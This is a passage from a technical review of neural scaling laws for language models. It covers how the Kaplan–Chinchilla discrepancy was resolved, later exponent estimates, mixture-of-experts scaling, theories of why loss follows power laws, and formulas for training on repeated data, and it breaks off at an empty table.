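Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the learning rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, and a model performs best if the decline ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model and measured losses partway through. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were higher than they would have been in shorter runs with their own schedules. This made training on less data look less effective than it was. Hoffmann's team showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but did not show that it changes the best split. In 2024 two other teams tested this explanation and found that it accounted for little of the disagreement.

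Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced the difference mainly to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. Kaplan had left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers. Their number grows in proportion to the width of the network, while the number of other parameters grows roughly with the cube of the width. For the Chinchilla models, Pearce and Song found this relation between the total and the number N of other parameters:

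total = N + 47,491·N^(1/3)

Embeddings make up 83% of a network with 1 million non-embedding parameters, about half at 10 million and less than 5% at 1 billion. Leaving them out matters little for large models but a lot for small ones, and Kaplan's models started at 768 parameters.

This distorts the split in very small models, where the total parameter count grows only as the cube root of N. Multiplying N by eight then doubles the total, so the loss responds to N with an exponent of α/3 instead of α. With α/3 in the formula derived above, the best N grows as C^(β/(α/3+β)), which is C^0.76 with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues. As models grow, the exponent falls back to 0.51.

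To reproduce Kaplan's study, Pearce and Song simulated training curves from the Chinchilla formula for 20 models in Kaplan's size range and counted parameters and compute as he had. The fitted exponent was 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule had a much smaller effect.

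Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's experiments with real training runs of a similar size. They used 16 models of between 5 million and 901 million parameters and two collections of web text, and analyzed over 900 runs. They started from the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured before correcting for batch size, and then changed the method step by step:

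| Change to the method | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.84 | 0.86 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 | 0.52 | 14 to 16 |

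The last layer turns the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It has as many parameters as the input embedding, but it takes real computation, whereas the input embedding is only a lookup table. Leaving out the last layer understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest.

Warmup is a period at the start of training in which the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. At small compute budgets, the best training length for a small model was about as long as the warmup or shorter, so small models needed extra data to get past it. After that, the best amount of data grew only slowly with compute, and it appeared that most of any additional compute should go to larger models. Porian and colleagues instead set each model's warmup to one token per parameter.

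The final correction was to the optimizer settings. Kaplan's fixed batch of about half a million tokens left the smallest compute-optimal runs with only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one other setting separately for each model size. This experiment kept the learning rate constant within each run, so its effect is measured from the warmup row, as a fall from 0.60 to 0.50. Balanced growth can therefore be found without a declining learning rate, although the decline does lower the loss.

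On RefinedWeb, the last layer accounts for 38% of the total fall in the exponent, the warmup for 31% and the optimizer settings for 31%. On OpenWebText2 the shares are 48%, 28% and 25%. These shares depend partly on the order in which the team made the changes.

The two explanations overlap, but they start from different numbers. Kaplan's published 0.73 already included a correction for batch size, which removed part of the optimizer problem. Porian and colleagues obtained 0.72 when they used their tuned settings but restored the old compute count and the long warmup. On their account, counting and warmup together explain the rest of the gap. Pearce and Song attribute nearly all of it to counting and did not identify the warmup problem. Porian and colleagues' division of the gap is better supported, because it comes from runs close to Kaplan's scale. Pearce and Song's simulation applies the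 Chinchilla formula to models far smaller than those used to fit it, and their own runs used very small networks.

Other experiments confirm that small models are easily misjudged. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised or lowered every Chinchilla model's parameter count by a fixed amount, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. Including or excluding embedding parameters has a similar effect. Multiplying every count by the same factor left α nearly unchanged.

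Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied optimizer settings in models with 4 to 268 million parameters. They could see no scaling law when they tried only four combinations of settings per model size, and they needed 256 to obtain an accurate one. Among the smallest models, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. They found that how parameters were counted made little difference, but they judged each law by how well it predicted loss. Pearce and Song were concerned with the split of compute between model size and data, which can shift even when a law fits the loss well.

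Porian's team tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favored that ratio, but their analysis of the tuning results suggests that any such effect was small. Their law also predicted a best model size for Chinchilla's compute within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size, although their experiments used far less compute.

### Does balanced growth still hold?

Most later studies of text models have found exponents near 0.5. Czech and colleagues collected published results, including these for models from Meta, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the Allen Institute for AI:

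| Models | Exponent for N | Exponent for D |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek, earlier dataset | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek, later dataset | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek, OpenWebText2 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| OLMo transformer (Allen Institute) | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Small differences in the exponent for N lead to large differences in the best ratio of tokens to parameters as compute grows. Suppose the best ratio is 20 at some budget. With a thousand times the compute, an exponent of 0.46 raises it to about 35, 0.58 lowers it to about 7, and Kaplan's 0.73 lowers it to less than one.

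DeepSeek's researchers attributed the spread in their results to data quality, arguing that better text favors larger models. Porian and colleagues obtained 0.52 on OpenWebText2, where DeepSeek had found 0.58. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated data, because OpenWebText2 has only about 30 billion tokens.

Some of the variation comes from the isoFLOP method. An isoFLOP curve is not exactly a parabola unless α and β are equal, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola lies slightly to one side of the true optimum. With the published Chinchilla exponents and a wide range of model sizes, this causes an error of about 4%. Testing a range of sizes that is not centered on the best one causes a more serious error, especially if the mismatch grows with the compute budget.

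Czech and colleagues recovered the Llama 3 data from a published chart and concluded that the isoFLOP method had overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%. Llama 3's largest model has 405 billion parameters and used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which works out to about 40 tokens per parameter. The correction would reduce that to about 16. They estimated the waste at 6.5% of the training compute, or about $1.4 million.

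Other researchers have reanalyzed existing runs. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) grouped runs by compute and found that the best model size grew as the square root of compute in both the Chinchilla data and Farseer, a newer set of training runs. Revised formulas such as *Skaling* (2026), which combines features of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's, fit the Farseer runs more closely. In *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer point out that studies still disagree on the best ratio, and that every step from the training setup to the fitting method can affect the answer.

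The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter also depends on the tokenizer. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) varied how much text each token contained and found that the best number of bytes of text per parameter stayed nearly constant. The best number of tokens per parameter therefore falls as each token contains more text. The exponents were 0.475 for data and 0.479 for parameters, again nearly equal.

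*Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the ratio minimizes training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models on much more data to make them cheaper to use, but according to Czech and colleagues, the largest models are still often trained near the compute-optimal point.

### Mixture-of-experts models

For mixture-of-experts models, N in the compute rule has to count only the parameters active for a token. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) replaces 6N with the operations that the active parts of the network perform per token. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) describes a common approximation of six operations per active parameter. By this approximation, training a model with 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, takes about as much compute per token as training an ordinary model with 3 billion.

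A developer then has to choose the total number of parameters as well as the active number and the amount of data. A theoretical analysis, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), concludes that active parameters and data should grow together. It also concludes that adding experts (parallel blocks, only some of which run for each input) can lower the loss but mainly changes the constants in the law, not its exponents.

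The experimental evidence is less settled. In one published law for sparse models trained on images and text, included in the collection by Czech and colleagues, model size N grows with compute C as C^0.36 and data D grows as C^0.66. For comparable models that use all their parameters, the exponents are 0.53 and 0.47. Under the sparse-model law, data would need to grow considerably faster than model size.

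Many experiments also cover too narrow a range to support confident extrapolation. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examined 24 published designs and found that 13 did not vary the ratio of tokens to parameters enough. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports 150 runs of mixture-of-experts models with up to 79 billion total parameters, but the models had at most 2.7 billion active parameters and were trained on 11 to 70 tokens per active parameter. The largest run used 8.1 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/700 of Chinchilla's training compute.

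The best design can also change with scale. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that the best share of compute to give the experts, rather than attention, rises steadily with the total budget. The best proportion of inactive parameters also depends on the task. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), models with the same number of active parameters answered trivia questions better when they had more inactive ones. On school mathematics problems, this pattern reversed once the number of active parameters was large.

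## Why loss might follow a power law: explanations from 2020 to 2026

Researchers fitted the first scaling laws without a theory of why loss should follow a power law or what sets the exponent. Older theories derived exponents of 0.5 or 1 for models with a fixed number of parameters, whose estimates improve as more examples average out the noise. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, pointed out that such models cannot produce the much smaller exponents found for language, such as the 0.095 in Kaplan and colleagues' data law. Hutter conjectured that any explanation requires data of unbounded complexity, so that there is always more to learn. Theories since 2020 disagree about what a model keeps learning as it grows, such as finer detail in a smooth function or increasingly rare facts.

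### Finer detail on a data manifold

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposed that larger networks capture finer detail. A network converts an image, which may have thousands of pixel values, into an internal description that varies in far fewer independent ways. The set of these descriptions is the data manifold, and the number of independent directions in it is its intrinsic dimension, d. For photographs of one rigid object in fixed light, d would be six, with three directions for the camera's position and three for its orientation.

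Suppose that a network with N parameters divides the manifold into about N cells and fits a simple function in each. The exponent then follows in three steps:

- In d dimensions, N equal cells have sides of length s = N^(−1/d). Halving the side takes 2^d times as many cells.
- A linear function in each cell misses the curvature of the true function, which causes an error proportional to s². Many networks do produce functions made of linear pieces, because their units (called ReLUs) output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.
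- The mean squared error is proportional to the square of that error, or s^4. Cross-entropy loss behaves in the same way close to its floor.

The reducible loss is therefore proportional to N^(−4/d). If the dimension d is 8, doubling the resolution takes 256 times as many parameters and divides the loss by 16, so the exponent is 0.5. The theory also suggests why power laws hold over such a wide range of model sizes, since improving the resolution tenfold in 8 dimensions takes 100 million times as many parameters.

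Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula with pairs of networks. A "teacher" with random parameters computed outputs from 2 to 19 input numbers, and "students" of various sizes learned to imitate it. They estimated d by comparing the distances between neighboring points in each student's last hidden layer. Across the range of input sizes, d was close to 4 divided by the scaling exponent.

They also changed the loss to the error raised to a power p, for which the theory predicts an exponent of 2p/d, and the results agreed. In another test, the teacher was a sum of functions, each with its own inputs. A network can learn such functions independently, so the exponent should depend on the largest dimension among them, not on the total. The experiments confirmed this too.

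The match was poor for language. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 for model size implies a dimension d of about 53, but the dimension measured in a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 was above 90. Sharma and Kaplan considered this consistent with the theory, because 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent and the loss can fall faster if the function has special structure. Their method of measuring d is also less reliable above about 20 dimensions. A single passage of 1,024 tokens gave a dimension of only about 7, so one number may not describe the manifold of text.

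Later fits widen the gap. The theory concerns reducible loss, and Besiroglu and colleagues' exponent of 0.348 for that loss implies only 11 or 12 dimensions.

### When noise sets the exponent

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument from model size to data. The team, which included Sharma and Kaplan, distinguished two kinds of scaling:

- **Resolution-limited:** The resource that grows is the one in short supply. With a large enough model, for example, the distance from a new point to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d). The exponent depends on the dimension of the data, as it does for model size.
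- **Variance-limited:** The resource that grows is already plentiful and the other stays fixed. The loss approaches the limit set by the fixed resource, and the remaining gap comes from random variation. That gap shrinks as 1/D, or as 1 divided by the width of the network, whatever the data.

To test the variance-limited case, Bahri and colleagues trained networks with about 1,000 parameters on far more than 1,000 examples, and very wide networks on only about 100 examples. The exponent was close to 1 for every combination of dataset, architecture and loss they tried.

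*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses that resolution-limited and variance-limited scaling occur together. At any point, the scarce resource has the resolution-limited exponent and the plentiful one has the variance-limited exponent. The small exponents in scaling laws for language models are therefore resolution-limited exponents, which are harder to explain.

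On real images, the relation between the exponent and d was less clear than in the teacher–student experiments. But Bahri and colleagues found evidence that the exponent depends mainly on the inputs. Merging the 100 classes of an image dataset into broader categories left the exponent unchanged, while adding random noise to the images strongly affected it.

### Rarer facts and Zipf's law

A different explanation starts from unequal frequencies. In most texts, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, and the third most common appears about a third as often. This pattern is called Zipf's law, a name also used for other distributions in which frequency falls as a power of rank.

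Suppose that a task consists of separate items, such as facts, and that item k comes up with a probability proportional to k^−(1+a). A model that has learned the n most common items fails on all the others. The probability that it fails is the sum of the remaining probabilities, which an integral approximates well:

missed share ≈ (1/Z) ∫ k^−(1+a) dk from n to infinity = n^−a / (aZ)

Z is the constant that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. If a is 0.5, Z is 2.61 and the most common item accounts for 38% of all occurrences. The table shows the missed share for several values of n, along with the number of examples in which item n would appear about once:

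| Items learned, n | Share of occurrences missed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.6% | 83 |
| 100 | 7.6% | 2,600 |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 83,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.77% | 2.6 million |

Each tenfold increase in n divides the missed share by about 3.2, which is 10^0.5. If every item takes up the same number of parameters, the error therefore falls as N^−0.5. Adding data helps less, because the remaining items are rarer than those already learned. Learning ten times as many items takes about 32 times as many examples, so the error falls only as D^−0.33. In general, the exponent is a for model size and a/(1+a) for data.

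Hutter derived the exponent for data from a learner that only memorizes, so it answers correctly only on items it has seen before. An item of probability p has a (1 − p)^D chance of not appearing in D examples, so the expected error is the sum of p(1 − p)^D over all items. If the items follow a Zipf distribution, where the kth most common item has probability proportional to k^(−(1+a)), this sum falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). Simulations with a equal to 1 and 0.1 gave exponents close to the predicted 0.5 and 0.091.

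Other distributions produced different curves. With a limited number of equally common items, the error fell exponentially. If the items' probabilities themselves fell exponentially with rank, the error fell roughly as 1/D. Word frequencies from the opening of a book gave an approximate power law that broke down for large samples, because the passage had a limited vocabulary. Hutter called the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning because it cannot generalize from one item to another.

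### Quanta

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same mathematics to skills as well as facts. It proposes that a network's knowledge consists of indivisible units called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. In this model, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, learns the most useful quanta first, and uses them with frequencies that follow a power law.

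If each quantum takes a fixed number of parameters and a fixed minimum number of examples to learn, the exponents are again a for model size and a/(1+a) for data. The exponent for training steps is also a/(1+a) if the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with this structure. It had 500 subtasks, each requiring a network to determine whether the sum of three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with a equal to 0.4. Networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, but the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, as the theory predicts. Many abrupt gains in ability can therefore underlie a smooth scaling law.

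The evidence from language is weaker. The researchers measured the loss of the Pythia models, a family of openly available language models, and obtained an exponent of 0.083 for model size. They left out the largest of the seven because it did not fit the trend. If the theory is right, the frequencies of quanta should fall with rank as a power of −1.083.

To check this, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and looked for groups that might depend on the same skill. They calculated how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on each token, then grouped the tokens for which these effects were similar. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers.

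The sizes of the groups fell with rank as a power of about −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they regarded the result as compatible with −1.083. But the scaling exponent is only the amount by which the slope's magnitude exceeds 1, so the measured slope implies an exponent of 0.24, three times the observed 0.083. An uncertainty of 0.2 allows anything from 0.04 to 0.44, a range so wide that the test could hardly have contradicted the theory.

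The loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than just one. Michaud and colleagues suggested that such tokens depend on many quanta, but acknowledged that a smooth process without discrete units might be a simpler explanation. They also treated quanta as independent, although some skills probably build on others.

Dependence between skills can change the learning curve. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025), the data come from layers of rules that turn abstract symbols into longer strings. A network can learn a rule only after seeing enough examples to detect the correlations the rule produces. In the basic version of this model, the learning curve is S-shaped rather than a power law.

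### Linear models with power-law spectra

Linear models let theorists calculate the loss exactly. These models predict a quantity as a weighted sum of features, and training adjusts only the weights. The data vary more along some combinations of features than along others. Each independent combination is called a direction, the amount of variation along it is its eigenvalue, and the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest is the spectrum.

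Lavie and colleagues explain that directions with larger eigenvalues are easier to learn. When gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method, fits a curve with a standard set of polynomials, it effectively fits the simpler ones first, then uses the more complicated ones to fit what is left over. Extremely wide neural networks can behave this way because their internal features hardly change during training. But practical networks often operate far from this limit and learn new features.

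Bahri and colleagues considered spectra in which the eigenvalue of direction k falls as k^−(1+a). A model that has learned the first n directions has an error equal to the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, which falls as n^−a, as in the Zipf case. Here, however, n grows in proportion to the number of examples as well as the number of parameters, because each example supplies information about many directions at once and learning does not depend on a rare item appearing. Model size and data therefore have the same exponent. For smooth functions on a manifold, a is inversely proportional to the dimension d, so this account and the manifold account can describe the same process.

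In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) solved a model in which the number of parameters and the number of training examples are both limited. They passed data with a power-law spectrum through random nonlinear features, and found that the features extend the power law to more directions than the original data had. They concluded that parameters and training examples should grow in proportion. The spectrum of their data had a limited extent, and the loss levelled off once the model had used all of it.

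### Why training time can have its own exponent

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, added training time to this kind of model. Suppose the eigenvalue of direction k falls as k^−b, and the error from not learning that direction falls as k^−(1+a). Gradient descent learns each direction at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue, so after t steps it has learned roughly the directions up to k = t^(1/b), and the remaining error falls as t^(−a/b).

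Model size also limits the error, because a model with N features can represent only about N directions, however long it trains. Its final error therefore falls as N^−a, as long as a is less than 2b. The exponent for size depends on how much the missing directions contribute to the error, while the exponent for training time also depends on how slowly gradient descent learns each direction.

With a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, the exponents are 0.5 for model size and 0.33 for training time. Halving the error takes four times as many features or eight times as many steps. This is relevant to Boopathy and Fiete's claim from the same year that enlarging a network is equivalent to training it for longer.

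The exponents also determine how to divide compute. If compute C is proportional to N times t, the two errors stay in balance when t grows as N^b. The best N then grows as C^(1/(1+b)) and t as C^(b/(1+b)), or C^0.4 and C^0.6 in the example. Since b must exceed 1 for the total variation in the data to be finite, the number of steps should always grow faster than model size. Kaplan and colleagues had advised increasing model size much faster than the number of steps, which would barely grow.

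Random errors from small batches of data complicate this rule. In *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, Paquette, Paquette and colleagues (2024) analyzed a similar model that sees each example only once. They found four main cases, which differ in whether model capacity, noise from the optimizer or the choice of features limits the loss. In several of them, the best model size grows as the square root of compute, whatever the exact spectrum. That agrees with the Chinchilla result, but nobody has established which case, if any, describes a large language model.

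All these calculations hold the features fixed. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, a later paper from Bordelon and Pehlevan's group, studies a model that can change its features during training. On hard tasks, changing the features nearly doubled the exponent for training time, so the spectrum of the original features does not always determine how fast the loss falls.

### Superposition

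*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes an explanation that does not require a power law in the data. A language model represents a token as a list of m numbers, where m is the network's width. A feature, such as "this text is in French", corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. At most m directions can be at right angles to one another. If the model represents more than m features, which is called superposition, their directions overlap and the features interfere with one another.

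For random directions in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/m. If interference causes most of the loss, the reducible part of the loss should therefore fall as 1/m, halving each time the width m doubles. Liu and colleagues tested this in a small artificial network in which they could control the amount of superposition. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for many different distributions of feature frequencies. With weak superposition, the network represented only the most common features, and the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did.

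They then examined openly available language models and found strong superposition, with loss falling as a power of width with an exponent of about 0.9. The Chinchilla results also fit a loss inversely proportional to width reasonably well. The number of parameters outside the embeddings grows roughly as the cube of the width, so such a loss implies an exponent of about 0.33 for model size, compared with a measured value of about 0.35.

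The cubic relation is not part of the theory but a design choice, since developers usually make networks deeper as they make them wider. If they increased only the width, N would grow as m² and the same argument would give an exponent of 0.5. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape has little effect on the loss, which suggests that added depth reduces the loss too. The theory gives no exponent for data.

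### Effective Frontiers and the division of compute

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, tried to derive all the scaling laws from the Zipf account. They ranked the patterns in a task from common to rare and defined the effective frontier as the rank that separates learned patterns from unlearned ones. The loss is the total probability of the patterns beyond the frontier. With a defined as before, each resource moves the frontier at its own rate:

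| Limiting resource | Patterns learned | Exponent for loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model size, N | N^g | ga |
| Data, D | D^(1/(1+a)) | a/(1+a) |
| Training steps, S | S^(1/(h(1+a))) | a/(h(1+a)) |

The constant g, between 0 and 1, describes how efficiently the network uses its parameters. The constant h describes how strongly training favors common patterns. Zou and colleagues assumed that the largest of the three errors determines the total error, so compute is used best when the relevant errors are equal.

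They presented the conflicting advice from OpenAI and DeepMind as two solutions to this problem. If data is unlimited, the developer has to balance model size against training steps, which they identified with Kaplan's result. If each token appears only once, the developer has to balance model size against data, which they identified with Chinchilla's. The formulas are:

- **Kaplan:** N grows as C^(1/(1+gh(1+a)))
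- **Chinchilla:** N grows as C^(1/(1+g(1+a)))

The measured exponents contradict this interpretation. Chinchilla's exponent of about 0.5 requires g(1+a) to equal 1. Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 then requires h to be 0.37. But Zou and colleagues derived a value of at least 2 for h from a simplified network and found values between 1.65 and 2.5 in their experiments. With h equal to 2, the formula labeled Kaplan's gives an exponent of 0.33, which is lower than Chinchilla's when it should be higher.

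Two solutions are also unnecessary, because Porian and colleagues had already traced the disagreement to faults in Kaplan's method rather than to a difference in which resource was scarce.

The theory correctly predicts results on an artificial task. Zou and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce 1,000 different tokens whose frequencies followed Zipf's law. For five values of a, the formula predicts data exponents from 0.231 to 0.524. The measured exponents ranged from 0.240 to 0.550, with an average error of 0.015. By design, learning one token did not help with another, which is the theory's main assumption. They did not test the theory on language models, so for language it restates known results, and it gets the relation between the two splits wrong.

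### Where the theories conflict

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, counted at least three distinct explanations for resolution-limited scaling and described the causes as poorly understood. Some of the explanations are compatible, but they disagree about how the exponents for model size and data relate. If learning means collecting Zipf-distributed items, an exponent of a for size implies a smaller one, a/(1+a), for data. The manifold account and the simplest linear models imply equal exponents. Published measurements make it possible to compare them:

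| Experiments | Exponent for size | Exponent for data | Data exponent predicted by the Zipf account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, WikiText-103 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, separate laws | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.071 |
| Chinchilla, refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.258 |

In all three cases the data exponent is larger than the size exponent, although it should be smaller under the Zipf account. Sharma and Kaplan noticed the same pattern in 2020. For Chinchilla, the measured data exponent is 0.11 above the prediction, while the standard errors of the two fitted exponents are about 0.02 each. Equal exponents fit the Chinchilla results well and the other two less well.

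The quanta theory could still hold if the number of quanta grew more slowly than the number of parameters. Effective Frontiers allows for this through the constant g. Setting g to 0.6 reproduces both Chinchilla exponents, but fitting WikiText-103 would require about 0.2. Without an independent way to measure g, the theory can fit almost any pair of exponents as long as the data exponent is below 1.

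The explanations also disagree about whether the data must contain a power law. Hutter's account and the quanta theory obtain small exponents only from power-law frequencies, whereas strong superposition produces a power law without them. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* notes that Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) also observed power-law scaling in networks trained on random walks through graphs, data with no explicit power-law structure. Zipf's law may therefore be sufficient to cause scaling laws but not necessary.

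### Has any theory forecast an exponent?

Several theories have correctly predicted exponents for artificial tasks, where the researchers controlled the relevant property of the data. For language, researchers mostly compared theories with exponents after those exponents had been measured. Sharma and Kaplan calculated a dimension of 53 from an exponent that OpenAI had already published, and Liu and colleagues compared their theory with models that others had already trained.

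In 2021, Bahri and colleagues came close to predicting how model size should grow with compute. They derived, for linear models, that size and data have equal exponents. Under the usual rule for dividing compute, this implies that model size should grow as C^0.5, which is almost exactly what Hoffmann and colleagues measured a year later. However, Bahri and colleagues did not present the result as advice for training language models, and it does not determine the value of the shared exponent.

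*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* is the most direct attempt to explain the power law for language. It derives only the exponent for data, using two properties of text. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^−β. Uncertainty about the next token falls toward a floor as the number n of preceding tokens taken into account grows, and the part above the floor shrinks as n^−γ.

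With D training tokens, random variation in the measured correlations is about D^−0.5. A model can detect a correlation only if it is stronger than this, so the longest useful distance grows as D^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the remaining reducible loss comes from the tokens beyond it and falls as D^(−γ/(2β)). More data thus helps mainly by letting the model use longer contexts.

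The researchers measured both properties in two collections of text and compared the prediction with transformers that they trained from scratch:

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, simple stories written by AI | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText-103, Wikipedia articles | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, ten times as much data extends the useful context by a factor of 3.7 and lowers the loss by about 35%. The measured learning curves agreed with both predictions within the margin of error. The researchers also plotted a separate curve for each context length and rescaled them using only β and γ. The rescaled curves nearly coincided, which is a stricter test than matching a single slope.

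This forecast still relies partly on trained models. Counting pairs of tokens is enough to obtain β, but almost every long sequence of words is unique, so γ cannot be obtained by counting. The researchers instead estimated γ from the losses of models trained on the largest dataset available. Different kinds of model gave similar values, which supports the view that γ is a property of the text. In WikiText-103, the correlations weaken at different rates over short and long distances, and the researchers used the rate for distances up to about 32 tokens.

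The exponents are also not comparable with Chinchilla's, because the researchers fitted the power laws without subtracting a floor. For the same Wikipedia articles, Rosenfeld and colleagues obtained a data exponent of 0.74 with a fit that included a floor. In the new experiments, the longest useful context was a few tens of tokens. Nobody has tested the formula on models that train on trillions of tokens and accept inputs of more than 100,000 tokens.

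## 2022 to 2026: formulas for repeated data and other variables, and how well they extrapolate

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted Chinchilla's formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to runs in which almost every token was new. Many developers do not have enough text to avoid repetition. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) gives 100 million tokens as a realistic amount of filtered web text for Basque or Slovenian. A model for such a language has to train on the same text several times.

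Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out three ways in which the formula fails under such conditions:

- It has only one variable for data, so a billion tokens seen ten times and ten billion tokens seen once have the same predicted loss.
- A larger model always has a lower predicted loss. In practice, a large model can memorize a small dataset and do worse on new text.
- The predicted loss grows without limit as the data shrinks to nothing. The true loss should level off near that of a model that guesses uniformly.

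Researchers have proposed several longer formulas to fill these gaps. Like the simpler laws, these formulas are best judged by how well they predict larger runs left out of the fit.

### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff's team trained more than 400 models with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, some of them for as many as 1,500 epochs. They kept Chinchilla's formula but replaced the number of training tokens with a smaller number, the effective data D'. Let U be the number of unique tokens and R the number of extra epochs after the first, so that D = U(1 + R). Then:

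D' = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

The constant R* sets how fast repeated tokens lose their value. Each extra epoch adds less than the one before, and the total never exceeds U(1 + R*). The fit gave an R* of about 15, which implies these values:

| Epochs | Equivalent epochs of new text | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 6.59 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.63 |
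| 40 | 14.9 | 0.36 |
| Unlimited | 16 | 0 |

Four epochs of training are therefore worth about 93% as much as training on the same number of tokens without repetition, and the missing 7% barely affects loss because loss responds weakly to the amount of data. In a direct comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens.

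The formula similarly discounts parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for the unique text. In the fit, these excess parameters lost value faster than repeated tokens, so Muennighoff and colleagues advised increasing the number of epochs slightly faster than model size. In their test with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, a model with 27% fewer parameters than Chinchilla's formula calls for, trained for more epochs, reached a lower loss than a model of the size the formula calls for.

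However, effective data can only grow with more epochs, so the predicted loss never rises. The measured loss did rise in some runs, for example some of 44 epochs. The team left most such runs out of the fit and expected that suitable regularization (techniques that discourage memorization) would prevent the rise.

### When repetition does harm

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, included the harm in the formula. They counted repeated tokens at full value and added a separate penalty for overfitting:

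L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P·R·N/U

The penalty doubles when the number of extra epochs or the size of the model doubles, and it halves when the amount of unique text doubles. The constant P measures how badly a given training method overfits. The researchers fitted the formula to hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs. Even this simple version fitted better than the effective-data formula on both their own runs and those published by Muennighoff's team. A version with four constants, in which each additional epoch does more harm than the last, fitted best.

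They then trained the model size and number of epochs that each formula gave as the best use of a compute budget. The losses, converted here from perplexity to nats, were:

| Unique tokens | Compute, FLOP | Chinchilla's formula | Effective data | Overfitting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
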